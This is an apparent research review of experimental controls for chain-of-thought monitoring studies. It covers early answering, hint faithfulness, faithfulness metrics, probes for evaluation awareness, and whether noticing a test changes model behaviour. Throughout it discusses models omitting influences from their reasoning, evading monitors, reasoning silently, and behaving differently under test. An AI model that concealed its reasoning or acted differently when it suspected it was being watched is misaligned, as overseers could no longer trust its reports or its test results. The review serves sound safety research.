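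*Thinking to Recall* concludes from pass@k over many attempts that recalled facts account for most of the benefit of reasoning. Their share may differ for single attempts. In another analysis, the paper reports accuracy with ordinary reasoning of 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures are comparable with the earlier ones, the dummy sentence alone produced more than three-quarters of the gain.

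The facts a model recalls can also be false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, but only 32.2% were correct when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, and the gap was much smaller when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Some gap remained, which suggests that a false fact can lead the model to a wrong answer. Deliberately inserting false facts, as in the test with mistakes, would give stronger evidence.

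These results also show why a closed-book control needs the same reasoning setting as the run with documents or tools. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets. In some cases, it nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Most of the questions asked for a single fact and required no deduction, so the model evidently held many facts that it could rarely produce without reasoning first.

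### Easy questions, hard questions

A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated how early such a model settles on its answer. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

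At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They forced the model to answer immediately, used probes (the simple classifiers described earlier) to read the answer from its activations, and had another model identify which answer, if any, the text so far indicated.

On the easier questions, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the harder ones, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as though undecided after it has become confident of its answer. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe was more than 90% confident of the final answer before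 the reasoning started, and its confidence didn't change.

In 215 of 522 responses to the easier questions (41%), the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout.

The researchers compared the two sets by measuring how differently the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A value near 0 means that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. That model's text lagged behind its activations even on the harder, graduate-level science questions.

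DeepSeek-R1 could also have written less on hard questions with little loss of accuracy. If it had stopped as soon as the probe was 80% confident, it would have written half as much text on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of its accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence would have cut the text by 68% and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

Moments when the model backtracks or has a sudden realization are a sign of real uncertainty, but a reader can't rely on them to identify genuine reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. However, in the paper's figures for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions, such moments appear in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise.

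An early answer isn't always final, either, and text written after a model seems to have decided can still be a useful check. On a question about Python, the probe predicted with 90% confidence an answer that was right only for an older version of the language. The model then identified the version specified in the question and changed its answer.

The contrast between easy and hard questions supports a fairly hopeful view of monitoring. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarizes a 2025 finding by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require a chain of thought. A model can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down, so if a harmful plan needs more steps, some of the planning should appear in the text.

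Yet a model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer even when that reasoning doesn't explain the answer well. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes this objection in its title. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that correct answers to grade-school math problems often came with invalid reasoning, and more often on the harder problems. The models in that study had no monitor to evade or other incentive to hide anything.

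Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026, *Legibility is Not Interpretability*) tested whether a reader can tell which reasoning steps affect a model's answer. They restarted small Qwen3 models 50 times from each step of their solutions to math problems and recorded how often the models reached the same final answer. Unlike early answering, this lets the model continue reasoning after the cut. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, a step in which the model suspected an error in a point's coordinates raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. An earlier step in which it suspected an error in its setup had no effect.

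Only 1.8% of the steps that the smallest model wrote with its reasoning mode off were consequential. As in the other experiments, difficulty mattered. Nearly all responses to the hardest competition problems had at least one consequential step, but fewer responses to easier problems did. Other models were poor at finding these steps by reading the text. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of what the noise in the data would have allowed. Even a required chain of thought can therefore be hard to interpret. This doesn't refute Emmons and colleagues, because a monitor may be able to notice that a model is planning something harmful without finding the consequential step.

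Du and colleagues also report that turning on reasoning raised the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step from 24% to 61%. They conclude that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The 61% doesn't support that conclusion, because the restarted models could still reason at length before answering. It shows that reasoning would reliably lead to the right answer. Only a run without reasoning could show that the models didn't need it.

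Which tasks require written reasoning also depends on the model, and the amount models can do without it has recently grown a lot. In December 2026 AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

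Forty minutes of competition math is a lot of reasoning to do without writing it down, though models may be better or worse at silently planning other things. An argument that a task is too hard to do without visible reasoning now needs a test of the current model on that kind of task, run without reasoning. Results from a model released a year earlier are not enough.

### Hints and the run without them

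Researchers also test chains of thought by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model chooses B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor, as it ought to. The hint is the context, and the no-context control is the same question without the hint.

Suppose that 30 of 100 answers match the hint, but the model had already given 22 of them without it. The hint can then account for at most 8. Leaving out this control would also distort the second part of the test, because the model had no influence to disclose in the other 22 cases. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 6 cases, all among the 8, the model disclosed it in 75% of the cases where it could have mattered. Without the control, the figure would be 6 out of 30, or 20%.

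Even the 8 may include some luck, because models often change their answers when they see a question again. The changes that *don't* follow the hint give a way to correct for this. Consider only the questions where the first answer differed from the hint. Let p be the share of them on which the model switches to the hinted option, q the share on which it switches to some other option, and n the number of options. If random switches are spread evenly, about q/(n − 2) of the questions will end up on the hinted option by chance. The share of hint-matching switches that the hint really caused is then about

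1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

With four options, p = 20% and q = 8%, chance accounts for 4 of the 20 points, so the hint caused about 80% of the switches. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 60% of all switches, and never in those due to chance, the corrected rate is 60/80, or 75%.

Random switches are unlikely to be spread evenly across the options. A model that gives most of its probability to B and C will mostly switch between those two. Repeating the run without the hint avoids assuming an even spread, because it measures how often the model switches to the hinted option anyway.

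The noise on a single question can easily be larger than the effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a method called cross-fit filtering in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* to make estimates of this kind more robust to such questions. Cross-fitting generally means using one part of the data to choose the items and another to measure the effect, so an answer that changed by chance can't both get a question selected and count as evidence.

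Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a no-hint baseline with 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model's answer changed and the new answer matched the hint, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs (29%). The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, so some of the changes may have been due to chance.

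The rates also depend heavily on how the experiment is run. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, compared with 39% in an earlier one, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a more lenient judge may explain the gap. Within Young's own data, judging the same responses in a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) made such a comparison and found that reasoning models mention hints much more often than ordinary models, even after allowing for false positives.

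In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) first record the model's answer without a hint as a baseline, then pick the hinted option at random from the others. A match with the hint therefore always means that the answer changed, so the 22 misleading matches in the example above can't occur. But whenever the model's first answer is right, the hint has to be wrong, so the results mostly concern misleading hints. The design also doesn't rule out chance, since any extra sentence in a prompt can change an answer. A sentence in which the professor expresses no opinion would be a good control for that.

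With this design, when three small models followed the hint, their reasoning left it out at least 80% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these explanations are incomplete because a short explanation can't mention everything. They sampled many responses to each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 responses per question, at least one response from Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor hint in nearly 90% of cases.

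This is weaker support than it sounds because a monitor usually sees only one response. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 independent responses will mention it about 89% of the time, but a monitor that sees one response would miss the hint 87% of the time. Sampling more responses also made little difference for two less obvious kinds of hint, one placed in metadata and one that marked the suggested option with black squares.

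A no-hint run doesn't always settle whether the hint had an effect. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on contested subjects, along with hints about what the user believed. They kept an answer only if it took a stance and the same model had been noncommittal without the hint, which removes cases where the model already held a firm view. But each question appeared in versions hinting at opposite sides, so a model that ignored the hints and always took one of the two sides would match the hint half the time. The actual rate was 43% to 58%. Comparing each model's answers under the two opposite hints would better test whether the hints had an effect.

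This problem has less effect on their main finding, which compares conditions. All 15 models stated a decision to tailor their answer less often when the user's preference came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. Experiments that put every hint in the user's message may therefore overstate how informative chains of thought are when a model works as an agent.

### Necessary, sufficient and complete

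A hint experiment and a no-reasoning run can lead to opposite conclusions about the same chain of thought because they test different properties. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines three such properties, using P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer.

The reasoning is sufficient if somebody who saw only the reasoning could predict the answer. Formally, H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains once the reasoning C is known, is low. Jia and colleagues measure this with a separate model. Sufficiency is often easy to achieve, because a chain of thought that ends by stating the answer is sufficient whatever comes before.

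The written reasoning is necessary if changing it changes the answer. Researchers can't establish this just by reading the reasoning, but they can test for it by having the model answer without reasoning, making it answer before its reasoning is complete, or inserting mistakes into the reasoning.

It is complete if the prompt provides no further information about the answer once the text is known:

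I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Hint experiments test whether the written reasoning is complete. If a professor's opinion in the prompt changed the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't reflect it, the reasoning left out something relevant.

Zaman and Srivastava found that a model's written reasoning can be necessary for its answer and still omit a hint that influenced it. They took responses that had followed a hint without mentioning it and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%. They count the reasoning as faithful in the cases where the answer changed. That is fair if "faithful" means that the text affected the answer, but a monitor reading the text would still not have learned about the hint.

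Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas with a hint that the person described was not in the wrong. The model agreed with the hint 95% of the time when it saw it, compared with 37% when it didn't. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The hint had usually settled the answer before the model began to reason, so even a step that mentioned the hint made little difference.

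This may explain an odd result in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. One of the paper's measures of necessity compares the model's probabilities for each answer with and without access to the reasoning:

D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Jia and colleagues tried the measure on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen's answers to depend more on its reasoning. The measure gave the opposite ranking, so they concluded it was unreliable. They prefer a measure based on gradients, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token, because it ranked the models as expected.

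But the removal measure may have been right. Suppose a model writes that it will answer B because the professor says B. If the experimenter removes this text, the professor's opinion is still in the prompt, and the model will probably answer B again. The written reasoning was honest and complete, but the model didn't need it to reach the answer. How often a model acknowledges hints is therefore a doubtful standard for judging a measure of whether the reasoning was necessary, though it is a reasonable one for judging a measure of whether the reasoning was complete.

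An experimenter can test separately whether a hint affects the answer directly or through the written reasoning. One run keeps the hint in the prompt and removes the reasoning. Another removes the hint but inserts the reasoning the model wrote when it had seen the hint. If the model still chooses the hinted option in the second run, the reasoning carried the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava used a formal version of this comparison, called causal mediation analysis, and found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

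## Testing whether a model detects an evaluation or only its format

Signs that a prompt is from a test can influence a model, much as a hint about the answer can. Many researchers believe that leading models can tell tests from ordinary use. If so, the models might behave better in tests than elsewhere, which would make safety tests misleading.

Test prompts tend to be multiple-choice questions or tidy word problems, while real users mostly write casual requests. A model that tells the two apart may have detected that it is being tested, or only that the prompt looks like an exam question.

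As a control for this claim, researchers lay out real requests like exam questions and check whether the model now takes them for tests. If it does, the format alone was enough to make the model think it was being tested.

Relying on format to recognize a test isn't necessarily a mistake, because few people send a chatbot questions with four lettered options. Writing the test like an ordinary request should disguise it from a model that relies on format, but won't help much if the model can infer the test's purpose from what the prompt asks.

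### Asking the model to classify transcripts

In the best-known method, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest AUROC from that study as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one.

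Li and colleagues built an updated version with 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting, and used the share of "test" answers as the score. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest.

Format alone could produce scores like these. Suppose that a share *a* of the tests has some visible feature, such as lettered options, and a share *b* of the real transcripts has it too. A classifier that checks only for this feature has an AUROC of

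(1 + a − b) / 2

If 80% of the tests and 14% of the real transcripts had the feature, the AUROC would be 0.83. In Li and colleagues' collection, 76% of the tests and 56% of the real transcripts are chats rather than agent sessions. A classifier that used only this difference would have an AUROC of 0.60, and using finer details of layout as well would presumably raise it.

The model that wrote a transcript also affects its score. Li and colleagues had six models judge real agent sessions from different models, and all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like. Which model wrote the session explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. If a study took its real transcripts mostly from Claude and its tests from other models, a judge could seem to detect tests when it was only responding to Claude's style. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using real transcripts from the same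 model family as the judge.

These real sessions averaged a "test" score of about 0.5. That makes the averages above 0.83 for benchmark transcripts less impressive, although the questions were not the same.

The wording of the question can reverse the result. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4's answer was "test" at most 5% of the time when the question was about the motivation behind the interaction, and more than 89% of the time when it was about the interaction's origin. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of realistic tasks.

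Any such question also puts the idea of a test into the model's prompt. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK without asking about tests. A strict judge found no sign of suspicion in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. A more lenient judge flagged 57–67% of outputs from the fine-tuned Olmo3 models, but mostly for reasoning about a role the prompt had assigned.

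### Reading the answer from activations

Researchers can use probes to look for the distinction without asking the model about it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote 203 questions, such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation, and recorded its activations with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no". The difference between the average activations for the two answers gave a direction in activation space. A new prompt is scored as more test-like the further its activations lie along this direction.

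The probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels prompts as coming from testing or deployment. It also classified 37% to 100% of the prompts in four sets of deception tests as test-like. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that current safety tests may already look artificial to models.

Some of the probe's mistakes suggest that it partly responds to format. One prompt from a collection of ordinary requests asked for the three least common values in a list of numbers. The probe classified the prompt as a test, and the prompt does look like a benchmark problem.

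### Separating format from purpose

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detects an evaluation or only its format. The experiment used a 2×2 design with every combination of format and purpose.

| | Test | Real request |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions |
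| Conversational format | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | Requests from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats |

Devbunova first trained a probe in the standard way, on benchmark questions and conversational requests of similar length, and applied it to the other two groups. Devbunova then trained a second probe on examples from all four groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that each probe labeled as tests.

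| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's labels tracked format almost perfectly. It labeled 94.5% of the real requests as tests when they were laid out like a benchmark, but it labeled none of the conversational test items as tests. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than style.

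The 94.5% may not all have been errors. Once DeepSeek has turned a request into a four-option question, it no longer looks like something a user would send, and a careful human reader might also call it a test. The result still shows that changing the format was enough to change the label, though Devbunova acknowledges that the model may have some other representation of being tested.

After the probe was trained on all four groups, its error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this to mean that the probe had learned the underlying concept. But every conversational test item came from MuTual, and every real request, rewritten or not, came from ShareGPT, so the probe could have learned to recognize ShareGPT's subject matter and classify everything else as a test. Testing it on new prompts from the same sources wouldn't reveal this.

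The 100% score on conversational test items makes that explanation more likely. Devbunova kept only the opening line of each MuTual dialogue. The probe identified every one as a test item, although it's hard to see how the first line of a conversation could show that. It may have recognized the kind of sentence that MuTual contains. The lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the two groups in the standard training set.

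Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe labeled any of them as tests. The probes had not seen prompts from these sources in training, so this was close to the check that the repaired probe needed, and the repaired probe failed it. The failure could be because harmful requests read like genuine ones and give a model nothing to detect, but that is also true of MuTual's opening lines.

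A stronger version of the experiment would use several sources for each of the four groups and keep some of those sources out of training.

### How open models do when format doesn't help

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to classify 500 of Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts. Twenty-four of the models beat chance, compared with about two expected by luck alone. The best was Qwen3-14B, with an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training models to follow instructions helped more than size did, raising AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while ten times as many parameters added about 0.07.

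They then ran 32 models on Devbunova's four groups of prompts. If the benchmark format is equally common among tests and real requests, *a* equals *b* in the formula above, and a classifier that uses only format scores 0.5. Several of the better models fell to about that level, including Gemma2-9B-Instruct (from 0.676 to 0.508) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (from 0.644 to 0.491). Both were right on more than 90% of the benchmark questions and on almost none of the rewritten requests, so they evidently relied on format.

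Gemma3-1B-Instruct had the best AUROC on these prompts, 0.622, although models that small were near chance on the transcripts. Phi-4-mini-instruct scored 0.329, well below chance, which means it generally rated the real requests as more test-like than the tests. Such large deviations from 0.5 in both directions suggest that the scores depended on accidental features of the datasets, or that the benchmark format wasn't equally common among the tests and the real requests. I would therefore be cautious about treating 0.622 as evidence of even a small ability to detect a test's purpose.

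The scores may also be low because nobody could tell which of these prompts came from tests. A human score on the same prompts would show how much of the drop is due to that.

Larger models may rely less on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with up to 14 billion parameters to explain their classifications, and had another model sort the explanations. Layout and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons given by models under 5 billion parameters, but about 60% of those given by the largest models. The larger models more often recalled a benchmark or reasoned about why someone would send the prompt.

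As the hint experiments showed, such explanations can be incomplete, but Singh and Chaudhary also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on them. They took 200 prompts that the models confidently called tests and had a language model replace the test-like wording. This changed the classification to "real use" for 46.5% of prompts with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 56.0% with the 4-billion one and 40.5% with the 12-billion one. The wording clearly affected the classification, but the effect didn't shrink steadily with model size. A neutral paraphrase could check whether some answers would have changed after any rewrite.

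None of these experiments with controlled formats included a leading commercial model. The models that Li and colleagues tested are much stronger and may well use more than format, but ordinary transcripts can't show whether they do.

### The reply that the model knows more than it answers

Nayan and colleagues argue that models can still distinguish tests from real use internally even when their answers stop reflecting the difference. They rewrote the SAD prompts in three ways and compared Gemma2-9B-Instruct's answers with those of a probe trained on its activations for the original prompts.

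| Prompts | Model's accuracy (%) | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5 | 0.996 |
| With a request for an answer in JSON, a data format | 51.0 | 0.983 |
| With a statement that the model is in a test | 42.7 | 0.991 |
| With that statement and a warning about retraining | 33.8 | 0.991 |

They conclude that the rewrites destroyed the answer but left the representation intact. However, each rewrite added the same text to test and real-use prompts alike and kept the original prompts, so the probe could still use their differences in wording and layout. The result shows that the probe still works when text is added. Devbunova's objection was that a probe might be detecting the format, and testing that requires changing the format of one class to match the other.

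The fall in accuracy is also less remarkable than it looks, because Gemma may simply have relied on the prompt's statement that it was in a test. When the prompt included that statement, the share of prompts that Gemma classified as tests rose by 42 percentage points.

The probe in the table was trained on other SAD prompts, so it could use any difference between the two halves of that dataset. Nayan and colleagues also built a probe from separate questions, as Nguyen and colleagues had done. For the same model, that probe had an AUROC of 0.707 on SAD at the best layer.

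The paper's appendix answers the objection better by applying probes of this second kind to Devbunova's four groups. Across ten Gemma models, the AUROC at the best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75. Some signal seems to remain when format is no longer a reliable guide, though the AUROC is well below 0.98, and the signal could still come from the differences between MuTual and ShareGPT. Averaged over all layers, the AUROCs were only 0.46 to 0.60, so picking the best of many layers may have inflated the best-layer figures.

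### Surface features and random directions

A surface-feature baseline is a classifier that is given the text of the prompts without the model's activations, just as the question-only systems in visual question answering were given the questions without the pictures. A probe has to outperform this baseline to show that the model represents anything beyond the surface of the text.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses this baseline for probes that detect other properties. Its text classifier uses only which words and word pairs occur, with more weight on rarer ones. For the sentiment of a passage, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83, and a method based on activations reached 0.97. The activations evidently contained information that word counts don't capture, such as the effect of "not" in "not bad". For toxic language, word counts alone reached 0.904, so a probe has much less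 room to improve on them.

Nguyen and colleagues' test-detecting probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They take this as evidence that the probe had learned meaningful rather than spurious features. But each baseline used only one number per prompt, and a classifier with access to all the words would be much harder to beat. They also trained a probe on the difference between "yes" and "no" answers without the questions about testing. It reached 0.682, so its advantage over chance was more than half that of the full probe.

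A word-count classifier trained on the same prompts would be an especially useful control for Devbunova's repaired probe. If it could also separate MuTual and the benchmarks from ShareGPT, we would learn little about the model from the probe's success.

The other baseline replaces the probe with a random direction in activation space. Two sets of prompts can differ so much that many directions would separate them, not just the probe's. Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They tested it on prompts from MASK and from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 for all six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

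This rules out the possibility that almost any direction would have worked. The direction could still be tracking format, because one that tracked the length or style of a prompt would also beat a random one, and MASK prompts differ from WildChat prompts in both. Heidari and colleagues argue that their matched pairs make such a direction unlikely. That is a good reason to build probes from matched pairs, but one of their own results counts against their claim. When they averaged over all the words of a prompt in Nemotron3-49B, the middle layers placed MASK on the opposite side of real conversations from the math and trivia benchmarks, whereas a direction that represented "this is a test" should place all the tests on the same side.

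Random directions could also help check claims about model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters, probes find a stronger signal in larger models. For each model, it uses the layer where the AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances to produce an extreme value. Applying the same selection to random directions would show how much of the trend the selection explains. The study also left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend. In Nayan and colleagues' probe results on SAD, which include Qwen, the highest AUROC (0.860) came from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

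### What a sound detection study needs

A study that claims a model can detect tests should include both tests and real requests in each format, drawn from several sources, and should evaluate the model on sources not used to train the probe. It should report results separately for each combination of format and purpose, because an overall AUROC of 0.5 could come from a model that guesses or from one that follows format perfectly, and a test designer should respond differently to each.

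Researchers should use separate data to make choices that raise a score, such as which questions to ask. Li and colleagues set aside 20% of their transcripts to choose the questions that worked best for each model. Using fixed questions instead lowered AUROC by up to 0.08, which can make a model look less capable than it is. Researchers who use probes should also choose the layer on separate data. They should train the surface classifier on the same prompts as the probe, and choose a layer for the random directions from the same options.

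The rewritten prompts need checking too. Some of Devbunova's early rewrites accidentally included answers, and the standard probe labeled only 55–70% of them as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. Nayan and colleagues recommend checking that paired prompts still mean the same thing. They also recommend running harmless or identical prompts through the whole procedure to see how much the results vary when there is no real difference between the prompts.

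Tests can also use material from real deployments, so that their format is less of a clue that the model is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which covers four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, found that estimates of evaluation awareness were much closer to those for real traffic in simulated deployment than in traditional tests. Anthropic gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to use in building test scenarios. A judge model then picked the test as more realistic than a real coding session 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would pick the test about 50% of the time.

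Such comparisons also need a control for order. *Measuring Eval Awareness: The Realism Win Rate Is Fragile* found that the same judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favored whichever test transcript came second. Position changed average win rates by 30 to 43 points, more than the improvement from using real material, so each pair has to be judged in both orders.

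## Testing whether noticing an evaluation changes behavior

If a model can detect a test, the test is misleading only if the model then behaves differently. The usual evidence of such a change is a transcript in which the model writes "this may be a test" and then refuses a harmful request. Researchers call this kind of remark verbalized evaluation awareness.

The transcript shows only that the model remarked on a possible test before it refused. The model may have refused because the request was blatantly harmful, which could also be why it looked like a test. It may have decided to refuse before it wrote the remark. Or it may have suspected a test from the start and acted on that suspicion, in which case deleting the remark would not change its behavior.

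Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. They took the requests from FORTRESS, a safety benchmark about national security and public safety, and chose the ones that most often made the model mention a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, and 79.8% of the time when it wrote that the user might be testing its limits. The gap is 45 points, or 35 when every request counts equally. Differences between the requests therefore explain some of the gap, and they may explain more of it because a few requests never prompted the remark.

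The prompt also largely determines how likely the model is to make such a remark. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri measured the probability that the open model Kimi K2.5 would write "The user might be testing" at each sentence break in its reasoning. Whether a prompt had ever produced a remark about testing explained 24.9% of the variation in each run's highest probability, while whether the run itself contained a remark explained only 0.4%. By this measure, the model is about equally suspicious in runs with and without the remark, so comparing them can show the effect of writing the remark but reveals little about the effect of the suspicion itself.

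### Removing the remark, inserting it or changing the prompt

To remove the model's remark about being evaluated, an experimenter cuts off the reasoning just before it and lets the model continue. Continuations vary even from the same starting point, so the experimenter compares several of them with others that start just after the remark.

The model may write the remark again. When Zhuang and Aranguri tried this, 66% of Qwen3-32B's new continuations contained the same kind of remark, and the experiment gave no clear answer. An experimenter can keep sampling until a continuation contains no such remark, but this favors continuations in which the reasoning happened to go in a different direction. It also excludes the cases where the model repeats the remark every time, which are probably the ones where its suspicion is strongest.

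The opposite approach is to insert a remark about testing into reasoning that had none. As with hints, the comparison runs need a neutral sentence in the same place. Even then, an inserted remark may affect the model's behavior less than one the model wrote itself.

Changing a cue in the prompt can also affect suspicions that the model never writes down. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) did this well in *Value Leakage*, which studied a different kind of bias. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop and varied which AI company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI, and it mostly didn't disclose this influence. Both prompts mentioned an investment, so that mention can't explain the difference. A similar experiment on test awareness could compare telling the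 model that a safety team will read the conversation with telling it that a billing team will.

### Small effects in eight open models

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) applied removal and insertion to eight open reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each. The first, on safety, scored responses for harmfulness from 0 to 4. The second, on alignment, offered choices in which misaligned behavior would be useful to the model. The third contained moral dilemmas, each with a utilitarian and a duty-based answer. The fourth contained political statements, on which a model could lean left, lean right or not commit itself.

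The researchers inserted a remark about being evaluated into the model's reasoning, either at the start or about a third of the way through. In comparison runs, they inserted a sentence about the model's own thinking that was unrelated to evaluation. To remove such remarks, they resampled up to 20 times until the model finished without mentioning a test. They also ran each prompt ten times without editing and compared the most common answer in runs that mentioned a test with the most common answer in runs that didn't.

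They measured the change in answers with Cohen's ω, which is usually defined as

ω = √( Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ )

Here qᵢ is the share of answers in category i without the remark, and pᵢ is the share with it. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one.

| Comparison | Effect of the remark on answers |
|---|---|
| Inserted a third of the way through | ω up to 0.06 |
| Removed | ω up to 0.12 |
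| Inserted at the start, political questions | ω of 0.27, or 11.3 points |
| No editing | ω up to 0.31, at most 3.7 points |

Knecht and colleagues conclude that these remarks have very little effect on what models do, and that a high rate of them isn't evidence that a model is gaming its tests.

The political questions are an exception. A remark at the start made models less likely to commit to an answer, while the same remark a third of the way through had almost no effect (ω of 0.01). Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. That would fit the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on easier questions. But a remark at the start also has more reasoning after it to influence, and no earlier text to weaken its effect. Such a remark might also matter if a model wrote it unprompted in its first sentence.

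The averages also hide differences between models. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety. On the political questions, GPT-OSS-120B shifted 26.1 points to the left, while the other models that shifted became less willing to take a side. Pooling the models partly cancels out these changes.

The models rarely behaved unsafely to begin with, because Knecht and colleagues tested them as released, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). This limited how far the scores could move. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a remark that made the model perfectly safe would lower that figure by only 5 percentage points.

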